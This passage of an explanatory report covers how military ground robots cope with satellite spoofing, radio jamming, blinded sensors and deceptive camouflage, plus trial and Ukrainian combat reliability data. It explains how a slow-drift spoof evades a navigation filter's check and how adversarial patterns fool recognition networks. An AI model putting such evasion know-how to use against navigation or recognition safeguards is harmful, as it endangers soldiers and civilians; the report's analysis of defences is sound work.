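Navigation software has some protection against spoofing because it usually rejects a measured position that is too far from the predicted one. A common limit is three standard deviations of the difference between the two. In the earlier filter example, the variances are 9 and 1 square metres, so the standard deviation of the difference is √10, or about 3.2 metres. The software then discards any position more than 9.5 metres from the predicted one, so it would reject a sudden false jump of 20 metres.

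An attacker can avoid this check by shifting the false position 1 metre each second. With those variances, the filter closes nine-tenths of the gap between its estimate and the false position at every update. If it updates once a second, the gap settles at 1/0.9, or about 1.1 metres, which is well below the limit, so each measurement looks fine. After a minute the robot's estimate is about 60 metres wrong. The attack takes skill, because the false signals have to match the real ones closely at the start.

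The better defence is to keep a second position estimate that satellite measurements never adjust. A robot travelling at 4 kilometres an hour covers 67 metres in a minute, and its wheel sensors can measure this to within a few metres. If a false signal shifts the satellite position by 60 metres in that time, the disagreement is obvious. The software can then drop the satellite position and warn the operator, provided its designers included the comparison.

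### How long other sensors can stand in

To estimate movement from inertial sensors, software adds up their measurements, and the errors add up too. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of:

½ × b × t²

A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate 18 metres out after one minute and 450 metres out after five. Wheel odometry counts turns of the wheels or tracks, and visual odometry estimates movement from how the scene shifts between camera frames. Their errors grow with distance travelled instead of time, so the position estimate worsens little while the robot is stationary.

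The table shows how long each method lasts at 4 kilometres an hour. It assumes the inertial error above and odometry errors of 2 percent of distance for wheels and 1 percent for cameras. These values are illustrative, and real ones vary widely with equipment and ground.

| Substitute for satellites | Time until 2 metres out | Time until 20 metres out | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors alone | 20 seconds | About 1 minute | Cheap sensors, vibration |
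| Wheel odometry with a heading sensor | 90 seconds | 15 minutes | Slipping tracks, heading errors |
| Visual odometry | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | Darkness, smoke, featureless ground |
| Matching camera or lidar data to a known route | No steady growth | No steady growth | Changed terrain, failed matches |

A position error of two metres can matter on a cleared lane through a minefield, while an error of 20 metres may be acceptable if the robot only has to reach the right wood. Combining the sensors delays errors of this size. Stopping also helps, because the software can then set the robot's speed to zero. This removes the speed error that the inertial sensors have built up, though it does not correct the position.

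Recognising a known route is the best of these methods for a supply robot that repeats the same trip. The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB), a biennial event for military ground robots, tests this method. Under the draft rules in ELROB's *Transport* (2025), a robot follows a human guide for about 300 metres between two camps and then shuttles between them by itself. The course may include areas without satellite navigation, fences, trenches and dead ends. A team takes a large penalty if it gives its robot the destination's coordinates instead of having it follow the guide.

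Twenty-one teams attended the trial in Switzerland in June 2026, and 11 entered the supply task. Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026), the organiser's account, reports substantial progress in autonomy but no system that met all the requirements. Many robots had trouble in woods, in narrow passages and with moving obstacles. Over 300 metres, even 2 percent drift is only 6 metres, so estimating position was probably easier than moving through the terrain without getting stuck.

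### Ways to keep the link

Every remedy for jamming moves the weakness somewhere else.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency hopping | The radio keeps changing channel, so a jammer must spread its power or follow the signal | Synchronised radios and a wide band of spectrum |
| Relays and mesh networks | Shorter hops strengthen the signal, and a mesh offers several paths | More machines to power, protect and replace |
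| Satellite link | The antenna points at the sky, away from most ground jammers | Limited data, a clear view of the sky, dependence on the network's owner |
| Fibre-optic cable | There is no radio control signal to jam and no need for line of sight | Limited length, snags and cuts |
| More autonomy | The robot needs fewer commands | Better sensors and computers, with less supervision during a loss of contact |

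When a radio hops over 100 channels, a jammer that cannot follow must spread its power across all of them, which divides J/S by 100. In the 6-kilometre example, this cuts J/S from 10 to 0.1. Against the hidden jammer 200 metres away, it still leaves J/S at 4, down from 400. Reactive jammers, which JED describes as intercepting and analysing a signal before responding to it, can recover part of the advantage that hopping takes away.

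Relays need careful placing. Suppose a drone carrying a 1-watt relay flies between the operator and a robot 6 kilometres away, with free-space propagation on every path. Moving the drone closer to the robot strengthens the signal the robot receives, but takes the relay's own receiver farther from the operator and nearer the jammer. The best position is about 3.5 kilometres from the operator, where J/S is 1.7 on both hops, which is much better than 10 but still means the jamming is stronger than the signal. Flying high enough to see over a hill also exposes the drone to the jammer.

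Controlling a robot through a fibre-optic cable avoids jamming of the radio link. Brave1, a Ukrainian government platform that funds and tests military technology, tried seven fibre-controlled ground robots in spring 2025, partly to see how they coped with rough terrain. Altman (2025) reports in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Controlled Via Fiber Optic Cables Being Tested By Ukraine* that Brave1 called the results promising but the technology unready for mass deployment. Brave1 considered the robots best suited to one-way strikes and high-risk combat. Supply robots that go out and return along the same route can tangle their cables with each other or with objects on the ground.

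Ukrainian units have since added fibre to the links they use at the front, but the published results of that test don't show how well the robots avoided snags. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine tests fibre-optic drones with up to 40-km range*, reports that the range in Brave1's aerial tests rose from 20 kilometres to as much as 40 in three months. Those distances are a poor guide for ground robots, because a ground robot lays its cable among rocks and ruts rather than from above, and may drive over it on the way back.

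Autonomy reduces human supervision and requires computing power. RAND notes that a robot can carry that computing power, which makes it more expensive and complex, or use a remote computer, which makes it depend on the vulnerable link again. It is also harder to justify sending a more expensive robot forward as bait.

### What trials have shown

Brave1's largest ground-robot trial, in April 2025, tested more than 70 robots from 50 teams on a 10-kilometre course. The teams did not know the route, and the jammers kept changing frequency. Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms* reports that most robots carried their stated payloads and performed well over long distances. Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* reports that most completed the route.

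Neither account gives the number of robots that finished, the links they used, or the power and position of the jammers. Power and position matter because "under jamming" could describe very different conditions. In free space, the hidden 1-watt jammer in the earlier calculation produces 160 times the J/S of the 10-watt jammer 8 kilometres away. Brave1 also funds developers and has a reason to publicise success, although Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tests over 70 land drones* mentions that long-range work needs special solutions for communications and navigation.

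The trial is decent evidence that many Ukrainian robots can operate under some jamming over a useful distance. It doesn't show how they would do against a determined enemy on a particular road. Brave1 also tested 14 aerial bomber drones, which had to fly 10 kilometres under jamming, drop a munition and return. Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1 tests FPV bomber drones for electronic warfare resistance and operational performance* reports that "several" succeeded. Air and ground links differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a pass-or-fail task gives a clearer result than a confirmed payload.

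Trials involving NATO members have had more basic problems. In February 2026 the European Defence Agency, an EU body, tested armed ground robots in the snow north of Oslo with participants from nine countries. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute that ran the demonstration, reports in *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* that unintentional interference disrupted communications beforehand. Much of the work went into making equipment from different manufacturers exchange data. FFI lists autonomous movement under enemy jamming among the problems still to solve.

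*ELROB 2026*, an attendee's account of the European Land Robot Trial (The Community Practitioner, 2026), describes a similar case in which a Canadian student team lost communications during the rescue task and had to borrow a mesh radio from a competitor. A bad radio can cut off a supervisor as completely as jamming.

Other recent exercises concentrated on coordination. Norway and Sweden operated eight ground vehicles at once from a command post while opposing drones dropped tennis balls in place of grenades, according to forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (2026). In *Experimental series 'Land'* (2026), Linnemann reports that the German army brought more than 40 systems and about 680 people to Bergen for three weeks. That exercise focused mainly on fitting robots into existing networks and finding out whether they made troops more effective.

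The European Defence Agency's *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (2025) reports that a five-week trial in Italy involved 18 air and ground systems, 333 missions and 280 hours of testing. The briefing includes no completion rate and no results under jamming. The mission count doesn't show how many loads arrived, which an army needs to know when deciding whether to trust a supply robot.

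### What the robot does when the link is gone

The robot must first detect that it has lost contact, usually by counting the seconds since the last valid message from the control station. At 4 kilometres an hour, a ten-second limit lets it travel 11 metres without a driver. A one-second limit cuts that to about a metre, but a weak link may then halt the robot repeatedly.

This check can miss a loss of video. If commands still reach the robot, its software may treat the link as working even though the operator's screen has frozen. Either the control station must confirm that video is arriving, or the operator must notice the freeze and send a stop command.

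**Stopping** is the easiest response to predict. The operator knows roughly where the robot is and can resume if contact returns. The 1992 U.S. Army manual notes that jamming may work only for the short time the jammed side needs to take countermeasures, so waiting can be enough. But a stationary robot is an easy target. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) warns that enemies may combine jamming with lethal fire, as happened to the idle robots in the wargame. If the jamming persists, the robot also stays where its receiver does not work and may block the only track.

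**Returning** toward the operator often restores supervision. In the near-ground case of the earlier example, a robot 4.5 kilometres from its operator has a J/S of 1.3. Backing up 300 metres lowers this to 0.84, which may be enough to reconnect. That takes about four and a half minutes at walking pace, during which nobody can intervene. If the enemy waits until the robot reaches 6 kilometres before switching on the jammer, the robot must retreat much farther. A robot that navigates home by satellite can also go to the wrong place if the position signal is false, so it needs a recorded route or another independent means of navigating back.

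The right direction also depends on the load. A robot bringing a casualty back from the front may restore its link by carrying on, because it is moving away from the jammer and towards home. If its crew had set it to return to the starting point of the current leg, it would take the wounded soldier back towards the enemy, so the setting has to change when the robot turns round.

A robot that **continues** will deliver the load if its onboard navigation is good enough. Sven Bjerke, a lieutenant colonel at FFI, considers the technology already adequate for transport on fixed roads or routes, but sees harder problems when a robot must find its way through terrain quickly. Without a link, human supervision is limited to the route, speed, permitted area and maximum time without contact that people set before departure, and nobody can warn the robot about friendly soldiers who have moved onto the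 track.

An armed robot needs a separate setting for what its weapon does when the link is lost. The vehicle can drive home while the weapon locks, which leaves a person in charge of every new decision to fire, but an enemy can then disarm the robot by jamming it. If the weapon is allowed to keep firing, jamming no longer disarms it, but the only remaining control is the limits set in advance, which spoofing can undermine.

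The accounts of the Brave1 and Arctic trials do not compare these behaviours, so the choice is still largely a matter of judgment. For an unarmed supply robot on an outward trip, a sensible default is to wait briefly, retrace the recorded route until contact returns, and stop under cover if it does not. The operator has to know that sequence and its time limits to work out, after ten minutes of silence, whether to look for the robot where the video froze or half a kilometre back down the track.

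## Can the robot's sensors be deceived or blinded?

Smoke, dust and mud can blind a ground robot's cameras and lidar, and simple disguises have defeated software that recognises people. These problems affect both navigation and target recognition. A robot that misjudges whether it can cross the ground ahead usually gets stuck or damaged, while an armed robot that misidentifies a target can kill the wrong person.

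Driving well does not make a robot good at recognising what it sees. RACER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA from 2021, produced some of the best off-road driving software. Its manager, Stuart Young, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that detecting enemy forces would typically need "different sensing and different algorithms".

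### What blinds each sensor

*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses a standard formula for what fog does to a camera image:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the glow of the fog. The fraction of light that gets through, t, falls as distance d and fog density β increase. If β is 0.1 per metre, 37 percent of the light from an object gets through at 10 metres and 5 percent at 30 metres, and the rest of what the camera records is glow.

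Fog weakens lidar more because the pulse has to cross it twice, which squares the fraction of light that gets through. In the same fog, 14 percent of the light survives the round trip at 10 metres and 0.25 percent at 30 metres. Droplets close to the robot also reflect some of the pulse, so the map may contain obstacles that do not exist.

Fog and smoke have little effect on radar. A 77-gigahertz automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least 100 times the size of a fog droplet, so the droplets barely scatter its signal. Smoke particles are also far smaller than the wavelength. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a research review, describes the effect of both on radar as negligible.

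Thermal imagers detect the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres. That radiation passes through many kinds of smoke better than visible light does.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal imager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or fog | Low contrast, then nothing | Short range, false points nearby | Little effect | Often works in smoke; dense fog and some military smokes block it |
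| Dust | As in smoke | A cloud can look solid | Little effect | Shorter range |
| Mud on the sensor | Blocked view | Blind sector | Weaker signal if the mud is wet | Blocked view |
| Snow | Few visible features, hidden ruts | Flakes cause false points | Little effect if dry | Little contrast across cold ground |
| Darkness | Needs a light | No effect | No effect | Works, but objects at ground temperature fade |
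| Tall grass | Hides the ground | Can look like a wall | Partly passes through | Hides what is behind it |

Radar produces a coarser picture than lidar, so it is worse at finding a small rock or the edge of a ditch. It also has to transmit, which allows an enemy to detect or jam it.

Combining sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail on 10 percent of a route. If the failures are independent, the sensors fail together on 1 percent of it. If smoke causes nearly all the failures, they fail together on close to 10 percent, and the second sensor adds almost nothing. Replacing one of them with radar would help much more, even if radar were less accurate in clear air.

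### Measured results in smoke

*AF-RLIO* (2025) reports an outdoor test in which a small wheeled robot drove through dense smoke from generators. Researchers compared its position estimates with precise satellite positioning. The error was 12.8 metres for software that relied on lidar and inertial sensors, and 0.55 metres for a method that combined radar, lidar and inertial sensors. Two other methods that used radar had errors of 0.63 and 0.67 metres, so nearly all of the improvement came from using radar.

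In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot recorded a route with lidar on a clear day and later repeated it by radar, with chemical smoke covering an area 20 metres square. The two paths were very close. This is weaker evidence than the satellite comparison, because the researchers could not get a reliable reference position in the smoke and had to align the paths before comparing them.

Radar can also guide a robot over longer distances. *Radar Teach and Repeat* (Qiao, Krawciw and colleagues, 2024) describes 11.8 kilometres of off-road driving along known routes, using only radar and a gyroscope, without human intervention. The errors are small enough for most supply tracks. The typical sideways error was 5.6 centimetres on the easiest route and 12.1 centimetres on the hardest, and the largest was 44 centimetres.

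### How fast and how far robots drive off-road

A robot can drive only as fast as its sensors let it stop. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that off-road software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took half a second to turn sensor data into an estimate of the terrain. With that delay and an assumed braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) needs 17.5 metres to stop. If smoke cuts its sensor range to 5 metres, the highest safe speed is about 17 kilometres an hour.

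A supply robot moving at 4 kilometres an hour needs only 0.7 metres to stop, so shorter sensor range is much less of a problem for the slow haulage robots that do most of the work in Ukraine than for a scout vehicle that has to keep up with tanks. In smoke, false obstacles and loss of position are bigger problems for the slow robots.

Sensors limit a robot's speed even in clear air. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself over rocks, roots and ruts at 6 to 10 metres per second. At higher speeds, the truck's movement smears the sensor data, and the sensing range is too short for the truck to react in time.

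RACER tested full-size vehicles at similar or higher speeds. In its first experiment, in spring 2022, teams completed more than 40 runs of about 3 kilometres and reached just under 32 kilometres an hour, according to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). By March 2023 the vehicles were running with no one aboard in the Mojave Desert, on courses of roughly 6 to 18 kilometres. Army Research Laboratory researchers took part to show that the teams' software could be adapted, a step towards military use.

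DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports 396 kilometres driven in 24.6 hours, an average of 16 kilometres an hour. In the programme's first phase, DARPA had hoped for 18 kilometres an hour with no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres. The announcement says interventions fell but gives no number.

The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of how the robots handled unfamiliar ground because the two teams had never worked in the area, had no sensor data from it and got no practice before the official courses. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the robots performed as well at night as by day, which is plausible because lidar does not need daylight. It reports more than 30 successful runs but does not give the number attempted.

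Academic trials cover much shorter distances but report interventions.

| Trial | Distance | Speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, Mojave Desert, March 2023 | 396 km | Average 16 km/h, top about 40 | Not given |
| RACER, Texas, late 2023 | Over 240 km | Top 48 km/h | Not given |
| Five off-road courses, 2026 | Over 1.5 km in all | Average about 17 km/h | 2 with long-range vision, 16 without |
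| Snow-covered course, 2026 | 1.4 km | Average 16 to 19 km/h | 1 to 4, depending on the software |

*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on five courses of a network trained to pick out promising directions in the distance from an ordinary camera image. A map built from lidar ends where the laser returns become too sparse, so a robot relying on it can drive into a dead end. Adding the network cut interventions from 16 to 2 and total driving time from 504 seconds to 326. It also makes the vehicle more dependent on the camera, which smoke and mud can disable.

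An unfamiliar object can lead a robot to plan a bad route even when its sensors work. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) reports a snow trial of software trained on about four hours of expert driving that included no traffic cones. One version planned a route straight through a group of cones, while a more cautious version avoided them by accounting for its own uncertainty.

The software assigns each patch of ground a range of possible penalties for driving over it. Suppose the patch with the cones has an 80 percent chance of a penalty of 1 and a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 10, while a detour through grass has a penalty of 4. The average penalty for the cones is 2.8, so a vehicle that plans by the average drives into them. If it plans by the average of the worst 20 percent of outcomes, the penalty for the cones is 10 and it takes the detour. In the trial, the cautious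 version had no collisions and one intervention, and drove about 6 percent slower than the same software without the change, which had two collisions.

Triest and colleagues also programmed the vehicle to accept more risk when it was making little progress, which helps it get out of thick bushes. A military version would need a different rule, because slow progress on a road where an enemy has placed obstacles is a reason for more caution.

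RACER came closest to facing a live opponent in November 2025, when soldiers playing the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center sent its vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a force-on-force exercise. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) quotes a sergeant who was pleased with the system, but doesn't report how far the vehicles drove, how often anyone intervened or whether the other side tried to blind them.

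### Why recognition fails on unfamiliar things

An image classifier learns which features separate the examples in its training pictures. If every tank in those pictures stands on a road in summer, the classifier may learn to rely partly on the road. A tank in a snowy wood would then lack some of the features the classifier uses to identify tanks.

The confidence figure on the operator's screen may not reveal the problem. A simple classifier gives each category a score s and converts the scores into a percentage. With two categories, vehicle and background, the confidence in "vehicle" is:

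p = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

Scores of 3 for vehicle and 0 for background produce 95 percent confidence that an object is a vehicle. That figure only compares the two categories, so an object unlike anything in the training data can still get a high percentage.

In the best-known military example, Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot from DARPA's Squad X programme to provide training data for its detection system. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to Paul Scharre for the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

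This is an official's recollection, without published data, of one early system after a week of training, and the Marines had also spent days with the detector. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was not indicative of what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less of a guide to 2026. It still illustrates the mechanism well, because the software had learned to recognise people walking and missed Marines who no longer looked like that.

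### Camouflage, decoys and misleading patterns

Camouflage hides a real object by reducing its contrast with the background or breaking up its outline. It works against people as well as software. How well it works depends on the sensor. A painted vehicle that disappears in a camera image may stand out in a thermal one because its engine is warm.

Decoys add false targets. Suppose there are k decoys for every real vehicle, and that the recognition software accepts a real vehicle with probability a and a decoy with probability f. The share of accepted targets that are real is:

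a / (a + kf)

If the enemy fields three decoys per real vehicle, and the software accepts 90 percent of real vehicles and 50 percent of decoys as targets, 38 percent of the accepted targets are real. Software that accepts only 10 percent of decoys raises this share to 75 percent, but it falls back to 50 percent if the enemy then builds nine decoys per vehicle. Cheap decoys can therefore remain useful even when the software rejects most of them.

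Misleading patterns exploit the particular features a network has learned. The usual example, which DARPA (2019) cited when explaining its research on deception, is a stop sign with stickers on it. A person can easily read the altered sign, but the software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Results on digital images tend to overstate how well such patterns work outdoors. An attacker editing an image file controls every pixel, but a printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle, light and dirt. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues tested a shirt pattern designed to fool a widely used person detector. It succeeded 74 percent of the time on digital images and 57 percent when people wore the shirt.

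The stop-sign experiment had a smaller gap. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) fooled their classifier in all stationary test images and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. Both teams knew the network they were attacking when they designed their patterns. An enemy may lack that knowledge unless it captures a robot or guesses which commercial software the robot uses.

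Seeing an object in many frames helps the defender, but successive frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If frames were independent, a pattern that worked on 57 percent of them would work on ten in a row only 0.4 percent of the time. The actual rate is probably higher.

Neither experiment took place under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and calls the resulting risk largely unknown. For now, smoke, nets and dummy vehicles are a more certain threat to a ground robot than a specially designed pattern. They are cheap, require no knowledge of the software, and also work on the person watching the screen.

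### What GARD and SABER have produced

Through its GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme, DARPA tried to find defences that work against broad classes of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often measured robustness in ways that had little to do with security.

DARPA's GARD programme released tools for testing defences. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs repeatable attacks against a defended system, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. The APRICOT dataset supports research on physical patches used to attack object detectors. Google researchers contributed deliberately simple defences as practice targets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had handed GARD's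 technology to the Pentagon's chief AI office. These tools are useful, but a testbed only measures whether a defence works and does not itself protect a robot.

SABER, launched in March 2025, is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test how vulnerable autonomous ground and air vehicles are in realistic settings. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan includes nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, followed by a similar stage with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that researchers have focused too much on the AI model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, data links or surroundings.

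SABER is the programme most likely to provide the missing measurements for ground robots. But as of May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) had only announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, and it reported no results. The US Army is already testing robots that rely on recognition. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test at Fort Knox of robots that can find targets and coordinate attacks.

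### How well the defences hold up

Developers can prepare a robot for unfamiliar conditions by adding smoke, snow, odd postures and known decoys to its training data. Young says that RACER's driving software can adapt to new terrain in a day, when retraining used to take weeks. That speed helps when the season changes. It helps less against an opponent, because developers must notice a new trick and collect examples of it before they can retrain the software, and the Marines took about a day to invent theirs.

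Defences meant to make networks resistant to misleading patterns have often failed once the attacker knows about them. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 published defences and found ways around all of them. Most of the tests used digital images, where the attacker has the greatest control, but the results are still a good reason to distrust a defence that only its own designers have attacked.

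Anomaly detection is meant to flag a problem without identifying its cause. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on healthy lidar data from a ground robot in a tunnel. The network compresses and then reconstructs 12 measurements, such as the number of laser returns, their brightness and how far the lidar and radar positions disagree. Its reconstructions are accurate for normal data and poor for unusual data. The robot switches from lidar to radar if the reconstruction error exceeds that of 99 percent of healthy examples, or if the latest lidar scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

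The system switched to radar in both smoke runs and did not switch unnecessarily for any sustained period in the clear runs. The trial had no independent record of the robot's true position, so it provides better evidence about switching than about positioning accuracy.

The detector may be too slow for a fast vehicle. It averages its error over the latest 50 scans, which take ten seconds at five scans a second. Thick smoke should trigger the switch sooner, but gradual damage could take most of those ten seconds to register. In ten seconds a supply robot covers 11 metres, but a scout at 36 kilometres an hour covers 100. An adaptive enemy could also try to keep the error below the threshold, much as a slow drift in a false satellite position can get past a navigation filter. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the detector against smoke, not against an adaptive enemy.

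Cross-checking different types of sensor is probably the most durable technical defence, because an enemy has to deceive several of them at once. A flat picture of a tank may fool a camera, but lidar will show that it is flat and a thermal imager will show no warm engine. The enemy can respond with a solid, heated decoy, which costs more and takes longer to build. Designers also have to decide what the robot should do when its sensors give conflicting readings. If it always stops, the enemy can halt it with a smoke grenade, but if it always relies on the radar, the enemy can concentrate on that one sensor.

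Handing the decision back to a person works well against patterns that mislead only software, since a person looking at the altered stop sign still sees a stop sign. It works less well against a good decoy, and frequent false alarms can change how carefully an operator looks. Smoke that blinds the robot's camera also blinds an operator who relies on it, and jamming may stop the robot's request from reaching the operator. In RACER's first runs without anyone aboard, the safety operator followed in a chase vehicle, close enough to see the ground directly, which a supervisor several kilometres behind the front cannot do.

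## How reliable have ground robots been in combat?

Ukrainian ground robots complete more than 30,000 supply and evacuation missions a month, but the published count excludes failed missions. Accounts from crews and commanders suggest the failure rate depends heavily on the task, the route and the weather. One robot made 18 trips in a month, while an officer described conditions in which robots failed to arrive four times out of five.

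### The official figures

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence takes its monthly mission count from Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to plan and track missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that Brave1 staff then check the results, and gives totals of 31,769 missions for November 2026 and 203,019 for the first eleven months of the year. The table combines the ministry's counts of missions and of units using ground robots, as reported in NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026), Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026).

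| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

Missions per unit were slightly lower in May than in January, so the growth over those months came from more units adopting robots.

The ministry describes the 2026 missions as logistics and evacuation. An article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald attributes March's 9,000 missions to robots carrying explosives, machine guns or rockets. This is almost certainly a mistake, because combat makes up only a small share of robot tasks.

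The Modern War Institute article reports that robots do 80 percent of the supply work in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90 percent around Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. But the commander of NC13, the brigade's strike-robot company, said that ground robots' share of frontline logistics fell from about 80 percent in July and August to 50 percent once the weather worsened and equipment ran short, according to Odessa Journal's *Up to 80% of cargo deliveries are carried out by ground drones*.

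The best-known claim is that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent. Rivero reports this as a result already achieved and attributes it to the Ukrainian General Staff. Bidochko is more cautious, saying that a 2024 General Staff model estimated that systematic use of robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports a 30 percent forecast by Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, but it concerns how far robots could reduce the number of infantry needed at the front by the end of 2026, rather than casualties.

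Robots have still very probably saved lives. David Kirichenko, writing for the Washington research organisation CEPA, describes an armoured vehicle sent to collect one wounded soldier. A drone hit the vehicle and killed its driver, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man. A robot that often fails can still be worth sending when the alternative is that dangerous.

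### How often they fail and how long they last

The Lowy Institute reports an officer's estimate that ground robots fail four times in five. He blamed the failures on Russian drones and rough terrain. The website AI Directory attributes the same ratio to a marine officer talking about evacuations, so it probably should not be applied to supply runs.

At that rate, a unit would need five attempts on average to bring back one casualty, and six failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time. Bidochko describes one such case, in which a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or hazards on the route destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive on a 64-kilometre mission.

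Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, gave another estimate after helping a different unit guide a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. The trip took two and a half hours because the Starlink satellite connection dropped every five metres. "If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail," he told CEPA. His estimate was for a robot with only one kind of link, while his own unit's robot can switch automatically between 16 connections.

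Supply robots seem to do much better. The news site Robot Today puts the life of a typical one at seven to eight trips before it breaks down or something hits it. This is a rough figure from a weak source, but it allows a useful calculation. If a robot has the same probability s of surviving each leg of a round trip, the average number of trips it starts is

n = 1 / (1 − s²)

If n is 7.5, s is about 0.93. Loads would then arrive about 93 percent of the time, or somewhat less often if robots also turned back or got stuck without being lost. A unit can therefore have a high delivery rate and still lose robots quickly.

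On the same assumptions, only about one robot in 13 would complete 18 trips. The Lowy Institute mentions a Termit, a tracked Ukrainian robot, that completed 18 in one month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. Either its route was safer than average or it was lucky, and soldiers are more likely to tell a visitor about a robot like that than about one lost early.

Loss figures are hard to interpret without the number of missions. Bidochko cites the head of the manufacturer Tencore as saying that one brigade reported losing two to five robots a day. Three losses would be a 6 percent loss rate over 50 trips but 30 percent over ten. Deccan Herald reports that most robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them, but this figure doesn't separate robots that need charging from those that were destroyed.

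### What ends a mission

Russian drones destroy most of the robots Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute. Sid, an operator, says in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* that the robot's front camera shows his crew only the road, not the sky. Predictable driving increases the risk from drones. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the 108th Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that he has seen operators use the same supply route for half a year. Navigation software handles a known route more easily, but repeating the route also makes it easier for an enemy to watch.

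Mines are harder to spot from a low camera. A Ukrainian serviceman was steering a robot carrying a wounded soldier to safety when grey smoke on his screen alerted him that the robot had hit a mine, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper.

Many missions fail without any enemy action. Sid's robot has a battery rated for 20 kilometres, but deep mud and snow drain it much faster. After one leg, the crew may wait six to eight hours for it to charge. The robot's metal tracks skid on asphalt as if on ice. Eugene's crews have lost robots to debris and abandoned power lines tangled in the running gear.

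A lost communications link can strand a robot that still works. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use. The jammers mainly target drones flying far behind the front, but they also affect ground robots that use Starlink. Satellite links therefore give less protection against jamming than they did a year earlier.

New robots also break down. Nazar, who commands a ground-robot unit in the 108th Battalion, said many models work in controlled trials but fail when first used in combat, though he gave no failure rate. He blamed overheating electronics, weak components, longer routes and black soil that clogs the wheels after rain, according to Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*. Soldiers in other units describe similar problems. Some foreign-made robots had antennas that shook loose, radio controls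 that failed when a friendly drone flew nearby, or a safety cut-off switch that ordinary driving could trigger.

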